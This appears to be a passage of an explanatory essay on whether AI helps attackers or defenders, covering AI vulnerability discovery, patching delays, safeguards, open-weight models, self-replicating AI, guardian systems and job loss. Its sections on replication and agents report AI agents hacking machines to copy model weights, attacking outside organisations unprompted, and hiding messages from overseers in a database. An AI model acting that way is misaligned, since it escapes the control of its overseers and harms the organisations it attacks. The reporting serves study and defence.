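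Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect to hold is:

S = A × (N − D) / N

The fraction (N − D) / N is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. For a program with 100 flaws and two sides that search equally hard, the formula gives these results:

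| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Zero-days the attacker holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search only a little for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort on both sides gives attackers more flaws that defenders have missed. Once defenders have found more than half of the flaws, extra effort on both sides leaves attackers with fewer to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Better AI tools act like extra effort for both sides, so AI would help attackers first and defenders later.

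LeCun's point about resources matters here, because an attacker with a tenth of the defender's resources would hold a tenth as many zero-days as an attacker with equal resources. But at the worst point, when the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, the smaller attacker would still expect to hold two or three, and one may be enough for a successful attack.

Defenders also need to be able to cover nearly everything to gain the eventual advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could stop nearly every missile, because some interceptors miss and a very large number of them would get in each other's way. If they are right, more missiles on both sides would keep helping the attacker. In software, defenders will never cover everything if programmers add flaws as fast as anyone finds them.

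Automated tools for finding software flaws could help defenders sooner. People search in their own ways, but automated tools may tend to find the same flaws. The more the discoveries of attackers and defenders overlap, the fewer zero-days attackers have left.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release publicly. The aim was to let them secure important software before criminals had anything similar. In the formula, this was meant to raise D while A stayed the same.

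Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* puts the partners' total at 129,000 or more verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and outsiders cannot check most of it. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained about this in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), and also rejected the common view that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

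In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates two skills that people often confuse. One is finding a flaw, such as a line of code that could corrupt the computer's memory. The other is writing an exploit, or working out exactly what to send the program so that the flaw lets an attacker crash it or take control.

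Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was harder to measure. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much running them.

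The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools, so it offers a useful comparison. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

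The clearest improvement was in the skill that attackers need most, which counts against the idea that AI favours defenders. Defenders get some benefit too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains widely used encryption software, said that a report with an exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer" (Help Net Security, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026). But a criminal with the same exploit would also have little work left to do.

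### The gap between finding and fixing

Apart from its partners' work, Anthropic has used Claude to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. These are the totals that Anthropic (2026) gave on its public dashboard on November 2:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
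| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reported flaws without an outside review. Anthropic says human review is what limits the pace, and that it has not had the capacity to report every flaw it has confirmed.

The security company VulnCheck counted fewer fixes in the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside these totals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The dashboard's count of 629 fixes is probably more accurate, because it includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. Even by that count, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known fix.

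Some of this is just delay, since many of the reports were recent. But fixes do seem to be falling behind. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity calculates that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. (VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.)

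AI has sped up the search for flaws more than the steps needed to fix them. A maintainer has to reproduce the problem, decide how serious it is, and write a repair that does not break anything else. Then everyone who uses the program has to install the new version. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies that scanned their own code with Claude were much quicker, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had paid staff and did not have to coordinate with outsiders.

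In October Anthropic began offering maintainers a free scanner that sends them Claude's findings unreviewed. This gets reports out faster but leaves maintainers to do the checking. How much work that takes depends on the project. Professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and judged only one invalid, although 11 others were duplicates, according to Help Net Security. But curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck.

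Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. It is easy to drop that assumption. If the defender fixes only a fraction p of the flaws it finds before an attacker can use them, the formula becomes:

S = A × (1 − pD / N)

When both sides search equally hard, S now peaks when each has found N / (2p) flaws. If p is less than one half, that is more than N, the number of flaws that exist, so more searching by both sides always gives the attacker more flaws to use. With 100 flaws and p at one eighth, the attacker could still use about 88 after both sides had found all 100.

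Present conditions are better than that, because few attackers have had a model as good as Mythos Preview and many of the missing patches will arrive eventually. But the calculation suggests that once defenders find flaws faster than they can fix them, funding maintainers will do more good than running another scan.

A patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Attackers can then target anyone who has not installed the update. Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

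The overlap between the flaws that automated tools find can also help criminals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will give developers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before making it public, down from 90. One reason is that a flaw found by one AI model is increasingly likely to be found by another. This overlap protects users if the defender fixes the flaw first, but while a reported flaw remains unfixed, it raises the chance that a criminal has found it too.

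### Do attackers exploit more flaws than before?

Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the number of security flaws publicly recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. That is about twice the total for 2025. Attackers use only a small share of them, which VulnCheck put at 1.4% in the first half of the year, according to *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО* (2026), a Russian summary of its findings.

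A low share offers limited reassurance because the number of exploited flaws also depends on how many are recorded. If 50,000 flaws are recorded in a year and attackers exploit 1.4% of them, they exploit 700. If the number recorded doubles and the share stays the same, they exploit 1,400. The share would have to halve to 0.7% to keep the number exploited at 700.

So far the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has fallen from its peak of 2.7% in late 2023, but not by enough to stop the number of exploited flaws from rising. In VulnCheck's comparison, recorded flaws rose by 45% and exploited flaws by 10%. Google's threat researchers count far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck but found a steeper rise, from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that most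 of the growth came from flaws that were already public. Google thinks attackers may have used AI to study the patches. Google's monthly count of zero-days rose less, from 8 to 11, although it jumped to 22 in August.

Attackers are also getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026).

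However, the record counts known flaws, so software can become safer while the count rises. VulnCheck attributes much of the increase to developers getting better at searching their own products for flaws. For example, Google's internal checks led to many of the recent fixes to its Chrome browser. A flaw that a developer fixes before disclosing it adds to the total but poses little danger to anyone who installs the update. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck linked to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Garrity concludes that, for now, frontier AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

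That seems right for large companies that can patch quickly, but it is less clear for everyone else. A count of exploited flaws also doesn't measure damage, since a single flaw in a common product can expose thousands of organisations.

### A weakness found in time

Defenders gain most when AI finds a flaw before anyone relies on the system that contains it. In July 2026, AI found such a flaw in HAWK, a method for making digital signatures. Computers use these signatures to confirm that a message or software update comes from its stated sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist attacks by future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

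*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts the work by far more than half. Breaking a method with 128 bits of strength takes about 2^128 steps, while breaking one with 64 bits takes about 2^64, roughly 18 billion billion times fewer.

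The search took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). No one had deployed HAWK, so nothing had to be replaced.

This is a real success for defence, but it depended on the discovery coming before HAWK was widely used. If banks and phone makers had already built HAWK into their products, the same discovery would have started a race to replace it, and $100,000 is well within the budget of a foreign intelligence agency or a large criminal gang. The case therefore supports using AI to test new systems before release, when the defender can still fix a flaw by changing the design, but it is much less reassuring about the systems people already use.

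### Proving that software is secure

Some researchers hope programmers can escape the race to find flaws by proving mathematically that a program has none of a certain kind. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made an ambitious case for this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that AI could write both the software and the proofs. A criminal's AI could be far more intelligent than the defender's and still be unable to break in, because it could not make a true theorem false.

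In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification says. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a program with 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. AI could reduce the work required, since it can now write very long proofs that a proof checker can confirm.

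The specification can still leave out something important. WPA2, the system that protects most home Wi-Fi networks, set up encryption keys through a procedure that researchers had proved secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device install a key it had already used, which exposed some of its traffic. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover when a device should install the key. AI could help find such omissions.

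Old systems are another obstacle. Hospitals, factories and power companies run programs that are decades old, sometimes with no written specification and no developer who understands them. AI could help rewrite these programs, but their owners would still have to test the replacements and switch over without interrupting service. Many criminals don't need a flaw in the software. If a customer types a password into a fake bank website, the thief can use it to log in to the real one, even when the bank's software works as specified.

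### Biology and fraud

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and phishing to future work, and neither fits their software model well. A software company can fix a flaw for millions of users by releasing one update, but protecting people from a disease involves physical work for each person.

Designing the COVID-19 vaccines, for example, took only a small part of the time needed to get them to people. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. The company spent most of those 11 months testing it and learning to make it in large quantities, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only a few days. A year later, many people in poor countries were still waiting for a dose, and many in rich countries had refused one.

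AI can shorten some of the other steps, for instance by choosing better candidates for trials or helping factories run more efficiently. But testing whether a vaccine works and is safe in volunteers still takes time, and people have to trust the results enough to accept the vaccine. If an AI-designed vaccine arrived unusually fast, some people might trust it less.

Attackers face physical obstacles too. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a chatbot's advice replaces only some of these. Defenders can also prepare without knowing which disease is coming, by improving ventilation, stockpiling masks and checking who orders synthetic DNA. These defences could shift the balance a lot in defenders' favour, but governments and companies have to pay for them in advance, and AI doesn't make that decision easier.

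Fraud needs less equipment, so AI helps the criminal more directly. It can write a convincing message in any language, imitate a voice or put a false face on a video call. In 2024 the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong mistook deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) for senior colleagues on a video call.

AI also helps stop fraud. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing detect and prevent a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, after criminals took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank had an advantage over a private person because it could compare the request with its other records. But one success doesn't show how often such systems work or how many frauds they miss.

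Even a good detector has trouble with rare events. Suppose that 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and that a bank's AI catches 95% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. In a million payments, it will catch 95 of the 100 frauds and flag about 10,000 honest payments, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms will be real. These figures are invented, but fraud is rare enough that any bank has this problem. The bank can make the AI less sensitive and miss more frauds, or it can phone thousands of honest customers. Criminals pretend to be banks on the phone, so careful customers may not believe the call.

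### Safeguards

Companies also use safeguards to stop criminals from getting help from their AI. If these worked perfectly, defenders could use a company's best AI and criminals could not.

Safeguards have improved quickly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to defeat the second model's safeguards. An attack that took ten minutes on the first model would take nearly seven hours on the second, which is enough to put off many amateurs. But AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, and a determined group can have an expert spend several hours on an attack. The extra effort also protects less if the expert shares the method, because others can use it until the company blocks it.

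Hacking requests are especially hard to filter because defenders and criminals ask for the same things. A thief may ask for an exploit, but so may a company that wants to know whether a flaw is dangerous. Strict safeguards would therefore take useful tools away from defenders. Anthropic addresses this by checking who is asking. Since October it has offered security professionals three levels of access with progressively fewer restrictions, CNA reports. The highest level is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic vets its members together with the US government. This is a sensible way to favour defenders, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may find it harder to qualify than a large security company.

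Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which the Atlantic Council describes as a safeguarded version of Mythos. Anthropic had to judge whether the new safeguards were good enough, and a competitor might judge differently.

### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards protect much less when a company releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. A filter on the company's servers doesn't apply to a copy on someone else's computer. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but a user can remove that training with fairly little further training. The company can't see what people do with their copies, suspend a criminal's account, or take the model back after discovering a problem.

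Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

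Removing the material therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill. A model that can repair code can work out a good deal about how to attack it, even if its training included little about hacking. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so anyone with enough computing power can also train it on the missing material.

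This approach may work better in biology, where a model is less likely to rediscover specialised knowledge by reasoning alone. In software, removing enough knowledge to make a model useless to hackers would probably also make it a poor programmer, and few customers would want it.

Open-weight models help some defenders. A hospital can use one to check its software without sending private code to another company, and a volunteer can use one without applying for access. Epoch AI reports that, according to the security start-up AISLE, even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. But criminals can download the same models, and they don't have to wait for a maintainer to approve a patch.

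## Could AI stop other AI systems from copying themselves out of control?

Police can arrest a criminal who downloads and runs an open-weight model, but an AI system that copied itself from one computer to the next would have no operator to arrest. Engineers worried about self-replicating machines long before AI could write a program, and one of the earliest defences they proposed was to build other machines to stop them.

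### Active shields

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described nanotechnology, the use of tiny machines to build things molecule by molecule. He warned that some of these machines, artificial "bacteria" able to copy themselves, could spread like pollen and destroy the living world in days. He proposed an "active shield", a standing force of tiny machines that would hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt germs. Heylighen's "global immune system" uses the same comparison.

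Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued against the idea in a *Wired* essay called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and Joy (2000) argued that nothing could prevent the shield from doing the same to the living world. He also thought that nobody could build shields in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. He instead proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, although he admitted that compliance would be harder to check when companies wanted to sell the technology.

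Joy's objection is strongest when the shield also replicates. One such shield was Welchia, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) released in 2003 that deleted another worm and installed Microsoft's patch. Its search for new machines produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks it was supposed to help. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) mentions an earlier debate about such "beneficial" viruses, where the conclusion was that they would be no better than ordinary antivirus software. A guard that stays on the computers where owners installed it can still do damage, but it can't multiply out of control.

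### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought relinquishing advanced technology would fail because China and Russia would treat an American halt as an opportunity. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he proposed building an AI guardian somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission, and would also help to end disease and scarcity.

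In Goertzel's design, the nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose. Within 200 years, it would also have to hand control to a more intelligent AI, which people would have had time to plan.

The proposal depends on the nanny being much easier to build than an AI that stays friendly while improving itself without limit. But according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a nanny safe would mean solving most or all of the same problems. Goertzel himself expected more trouble with a system whose designers had a weak understanding of its inner workings than with one that had an explicit list of goals. Today's language models, whose goals come from training, are closer to the first kind.

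Turchin and colleagues also discuss a less centralised guardian, a network of AI systems that police each other. Together they would be more intelligent than any single rogue system, so they could stop it from growing. LeCun makes a similar argument about good AI and bad AI. In both cases, the defenders have to act before the rogue system has made enough copies to overwhelm them.

### The stages of replication

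RepliBench, a benchmark from AISI, divides self-replication into four abilities:

- **Obtaining resources:** getting the money or computing power to run new copies.
- **Obtaining weights:** getting hold of the model's parameters, without which there is nothing to copy.
- **Replicating:** getting a copy to run on a new computer.
- **Persisting:** keeping access to that computer and staying out of human control for a long time.

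An open-weight model can skip most of the second stage, but a proprietary model would have to get its parameters out of its developer's systems.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 RepliBench tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. AISI had seen no model try to replicate without being told to, and thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

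An agent with a 60% success rate on separate tasks also has much less than a 60% chance of replicating. If it had to complete four stages in a row, with an independent 60% chance at each, it would get through all of them about 13% of the time (0.6^4). In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) tested whether copies could keep going in different computing environments and also found significant obstacles, including models losing track of earlier information and making poor decisions when several agents worked together.

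### From separate stages to a chain

Models have since become much better at the third stage. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told agents to break into other computers on a closed network and start a working copy of a model there. The best success rate had risen from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Each copy could then attack another machine. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports that the study was said to be the first of its kind.

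Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 81% success rate, but Palisade Research had it copy the weights of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, rather than its own. GPT-5.4 succeeded at the same task in 33% of attempts. A Qwen model with only 27 billion parameters also succeeded in 33% of attempts, which may be more worrying because anyone can download it.

Palisade had planted the security flaws that the agents used. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared many such test environments to "soft jelly". He also said that a large model would have to send about 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new machine, which a company with even moderate monitoring should notice. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites a separate argument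 that the ability to copy itself does not alone make a system dangerous, and that its goals, independence and access to tools matter more.

Smaller models are easier to move. In October, Anthropic tested whether they could spread through cheap household devices, which often have poor security. In one experiment, a Google model with 26 billion parameters ran across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but struggled to complete the full sequence. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and stronger models completed it after Anthropic removed some of the security measures, as The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports.

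Anthropic concluded that small models might be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. It expected the first self-replicating models to spread slowly. Its experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026).

Outside experts were divided over Anthropic's warning. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis, and finds "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the warning. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks it is reasonable to consider the danger but says nobody yet knows how likely it is.

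AISI's 2025 finding that models struggle to copy themselves onto new machines is therefore out of date, at least for poorly defended machines. The newer tests provide much less evidence about persistence, because a copy that starts successfully may not survive attempts to remove it.

### Agents that reached outside systems

Agents also attacked outside systems in 2026 without being told to. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a test of hacking skill. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the test's 122 runs, which used several models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

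OpenAI disclosed another case, in which agents secretly left each other messages in an internal database during security tests. Researchers removed that channel, but the agents found another way to communicate, and one later tried to hack a different company, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

Neither case was sustained replication. An agent can attack a distant computer while its model still runs on its developer's servers, and it stops when the developer turns those servers off. If a model had copied itself to thousands of other people's computers, no one could stop all the copies by turning off one set of servers. The incidents still make replication more worrying, because they weaken the assumption that an agent would try it only if told to.

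### The reproduction number

Defenders don't have to prevent every copy. Epidemiologists judge whether a disease will spread by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each patient infects. For self-replicating AI, R is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone shuts it down. If there are N₀ copies at first, the expected number in the nth generation is:

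N = N₀ × R^n

The table starts with 100 copies and shows the number in the tenth generation.

| R | Copies in the tenth generation |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | About 5,800 |
| 1.2 | About 620 |
| 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.8 | About 11 |
| 0.5 | Probably none |

When R is below 1, the outbreak shrinks even though some copies still succeed. At R = 0.8, the original 100 copies and all their descendants would add up to about 500 before they died out.

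R can be broken down into three quantities:

R = attempts per day × chance that an attempt succeeds × days before shutdown

Suppose a copy tries to infect one computer a day, succeeds 5% of the time and survives for 30 days. Then R is 1.5. If defenders found each copy after 16 days instead of 30, R would fall to 0.8. The effects of separate measures also multiply. Cutting either the success rate or the survival time by 30% would leave R at 1.05, which is still above 1, but cutting both by 30% would lower it to about 0.74.

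These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of R for AI. An average R can also mislead, because the outbreak would continue for as long as R was above 1 anywhere. Copies might die out quickly in well-run company networks but keep spreading among old household devices. R can also change, because an AI system might find a new method after defenders block the old one, while an ordinary worm keeps using the methods its author gave it.

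R doesn't measure speed either. If each generation takes a day, defenders have ten days before 100 copies become 5,800, but they have ten months if each takes a month. Anthropic expects early replicators to be slow, which is somewhat reassuring, though it also expects faster ones to follow.

### What AI can do, and what it can't

Defensive AI can lower all three quantities. It can look for weak devices before a replicator finds them. If R is 1.5 and targets are chosen at random, securing a third of the vulnerable machines lowers R to 1. AI can also watch networks for large transfers or unexplained computing work, which reduces how long each copy runs. After one copy is caught, AI can study how it got in and warn other defenders within minutes.

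The household devices that Anthropic tested are hard to defend this way. Few people monitor the traffic from a television box, and its manufacturer may no longer exist. As with software patching, AI can find the problem but cannot make anyone fix it. Laws can do more here. Since 2024, Britain has banned the sale of smart devices with easily guessed default passwords, which should make new devices harder to break into.

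Cloud companies are in a stronger position because they own the computers they rent out. They can see unusual activity and switch off a customer's machines at once. They can also check customers' identities, which would make it harder for an AI system to rent computing power under a false name. But RepliBench includes tasks on passing identity checks and buying computing power, and models did best at the part covering money and computing power. Those tasks were simplified, but checks that rely on uploaded documents probably won't be enough for long. One company's precautions also help less if the AI system can rent from a less careful company.

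An AI developer has similar power over agents that copy only their own instructions and keep using a model on the developer's servers. It can cut off their access, even if they are using stolen accounts, but it can't do this to an agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model.

Removing an AI's copies from other people's computers is mostly a legal question. In December 2023, a US court allowed American authorities to delete malicious software from hundreds of home and office routers that had been taken over by hackers linked to the Chinese government. The permission covered only routers in the United States. A defensive AI might have found the routers sooner, but its operators would still have needed the court's permission to change them.

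### Objections to guardian systems

A guardian AI may have the same flaws as the systems it guards against. If both come from the same model, a message that deceives one may deceive the other. Two copies might also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did with each other. Drexler's answer to the general problem was design diversity, or building several systems in different ways so that one mistake doesn't make them all fail. This is sound engineering, but it is harder with AI because models from different companies can share mistakes, as with AI judges. A better way to get diversity is to combine AI with simple tools that work differently, such as a fixed limit on how much data a device may send.

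The power a guardian needs is a more serious problem for Goertzel's version than for antivirus software, because worldwide surveillance and an army of robots would be dangerous in anyone's hands. Goertzel compared the nanny to government, which people dislike but need, and argued that power corrupts people because of human psychology, which an AI need not share. This argument doesn't address the people who control the AI, or an AI that learned the wrong goals in training. The time limit might not be kept either. A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, considers a nanny that would hold back superhuman AI for ever.

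Turchin and colleagues add that the project could cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. If an American guardian shut down a Chinese laboratory, China could see this as an act of war, and might attack before the guardian was ready. A global guardian would therefore need something close to a world government, which they think is unlikely to form peacefully.

Guardians can also make mistakes faster than people can correct them. An essay published by Nanotechnology Now argued that if a defence against nanotechnology must act instantly, people have no time to check whether the attack is real, but handing the decision to a computer risks a catastrophic error. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airlines. The company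 withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

One reply is to let the guardian act alone only when people can easily reverse what it does. It could disconnect a suspicious device for an hour, but a person would have to approve wiping it. Companies can also send updates to a few machines first. Both precautions take time, so they work best against slow replicators. Against a fast one, defenders would have to accept either more false alarms or more copies.

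### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, has proposed a guardian that would not be an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would develop theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

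Such a system could act as a guardrail on ordinary agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that chance was above a fixed limit. Suppose an agent tried to transfer a large file to an unfamiliar server. The Scientist AI could judge that the file was probably a copy of the agent without wanting to protect people. Since it would have no goals of its own, it should also have no reason to help the agent escape.

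The Scientist AI proposal addresses the fear that a guardian will seek power or side with other AI systems, but it doesn't remove the risk of shared mistakes. Developers would also have to make sure that training had not given the system hidden goals, and people would have to define "serious harm" and choose the limit. Commercial pressure could push companies to give the system more autonomy. Turchin and colleagues cite the writer Gwern's argument that AI tools tend to turn into agents because agents are more efficient. A company might first ask the Scientist AI whether a plan is safe, then ask it for a safer plan, and finally let it carry out the plan.

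The guardrail also works only on agents whose operators use it. A criminal could leave it out, and a copy on a hijacked television box would run without it. The guardrail would therefore mainly reduce the number of systems that escape, without changing R for those that do. At R = 1.5, an outbreak that starts with one copy instead of 100 takes about 11 more generations to reach the same expected size, and it may die out first. If the number of new copies varies at random according to a Poisson distribution, as in simple epidemic models, a single copy's line has about a 42% chance of dying out by itself, while there is almost no chance that the lines of 100 copies would all die out.

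## Can AI make up for the jobs it removes?

Jobs can disappear even when AI does what its owner wants. A company that replaces its bookkeepers with software breaks no law, and its customers may get lower prices. Marc Andreessen starts from those lower prices when he argues that AI will create new work for the people it replaces.

### Cheaper goods and new work

When a machine takes over a task, the work costs less, and competition pushes companies to lower their prices. Customers then buy more of the product or spend the savings on something else, and companies hire people to meet that demand. Shin reports that Andreessen expects new industries to grow this way and concludes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

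Andreessen thinks people who fear permanent job loss are committing the "lump of labour" fallacy, the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. If a town always needed 1,000 hours of work a week and machines did 400 of them, only 600 would be left for people. But the town's needs grow, because people who can buy food cheaply start to want restaurant meals and holidays.

David George of Andreessen's investment firm restated the case in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026). About a third of American workers farmed in the early twentieth century. By 2017 only about 2% did, although farm output had almost tripled, and everyone else had found work in the rest of the economy. After spreadsheets arrived, the United States lost about 1 million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. George concedes that demand for some things is limited,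 since few families want a third car, and that some workers will face painful transitions.

This history is good evidence that automation need not cause lasting mass unemployment, but weaker evidence of what happened to the people whose jobs disappeared. George gives the example of travel agents. American travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, and those who remain earn 99% of the average private-sector wage, up from 87%. George says the others found work elsewhere, citing the share of all Americans who have jobs. But that share can recover when young people take new jobs, even if former travel agents never earn as much again. The average wage at the agencies may also have risen partly because the lowest-paid agents left.

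### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, give a more careful account, in which automation has no fixed effect on employment. It depends on the balance of three effects:

- **Displacement:** machines take over tasks that people used to do.
- **Productivity:** lower costs raise demand for the tasks that people still do, in the same industry or elsewhere.
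- **Reinstatement:** new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American employment grew more slowly over the previous three decades because automation displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks for workers appeared more slowly and productivity grew less. They warn about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace a worker but save little money. A clumsy telephone menu may eliminate a receptionist's job without lowering prices noticeably, so it creates little new demand that could lead to another job.

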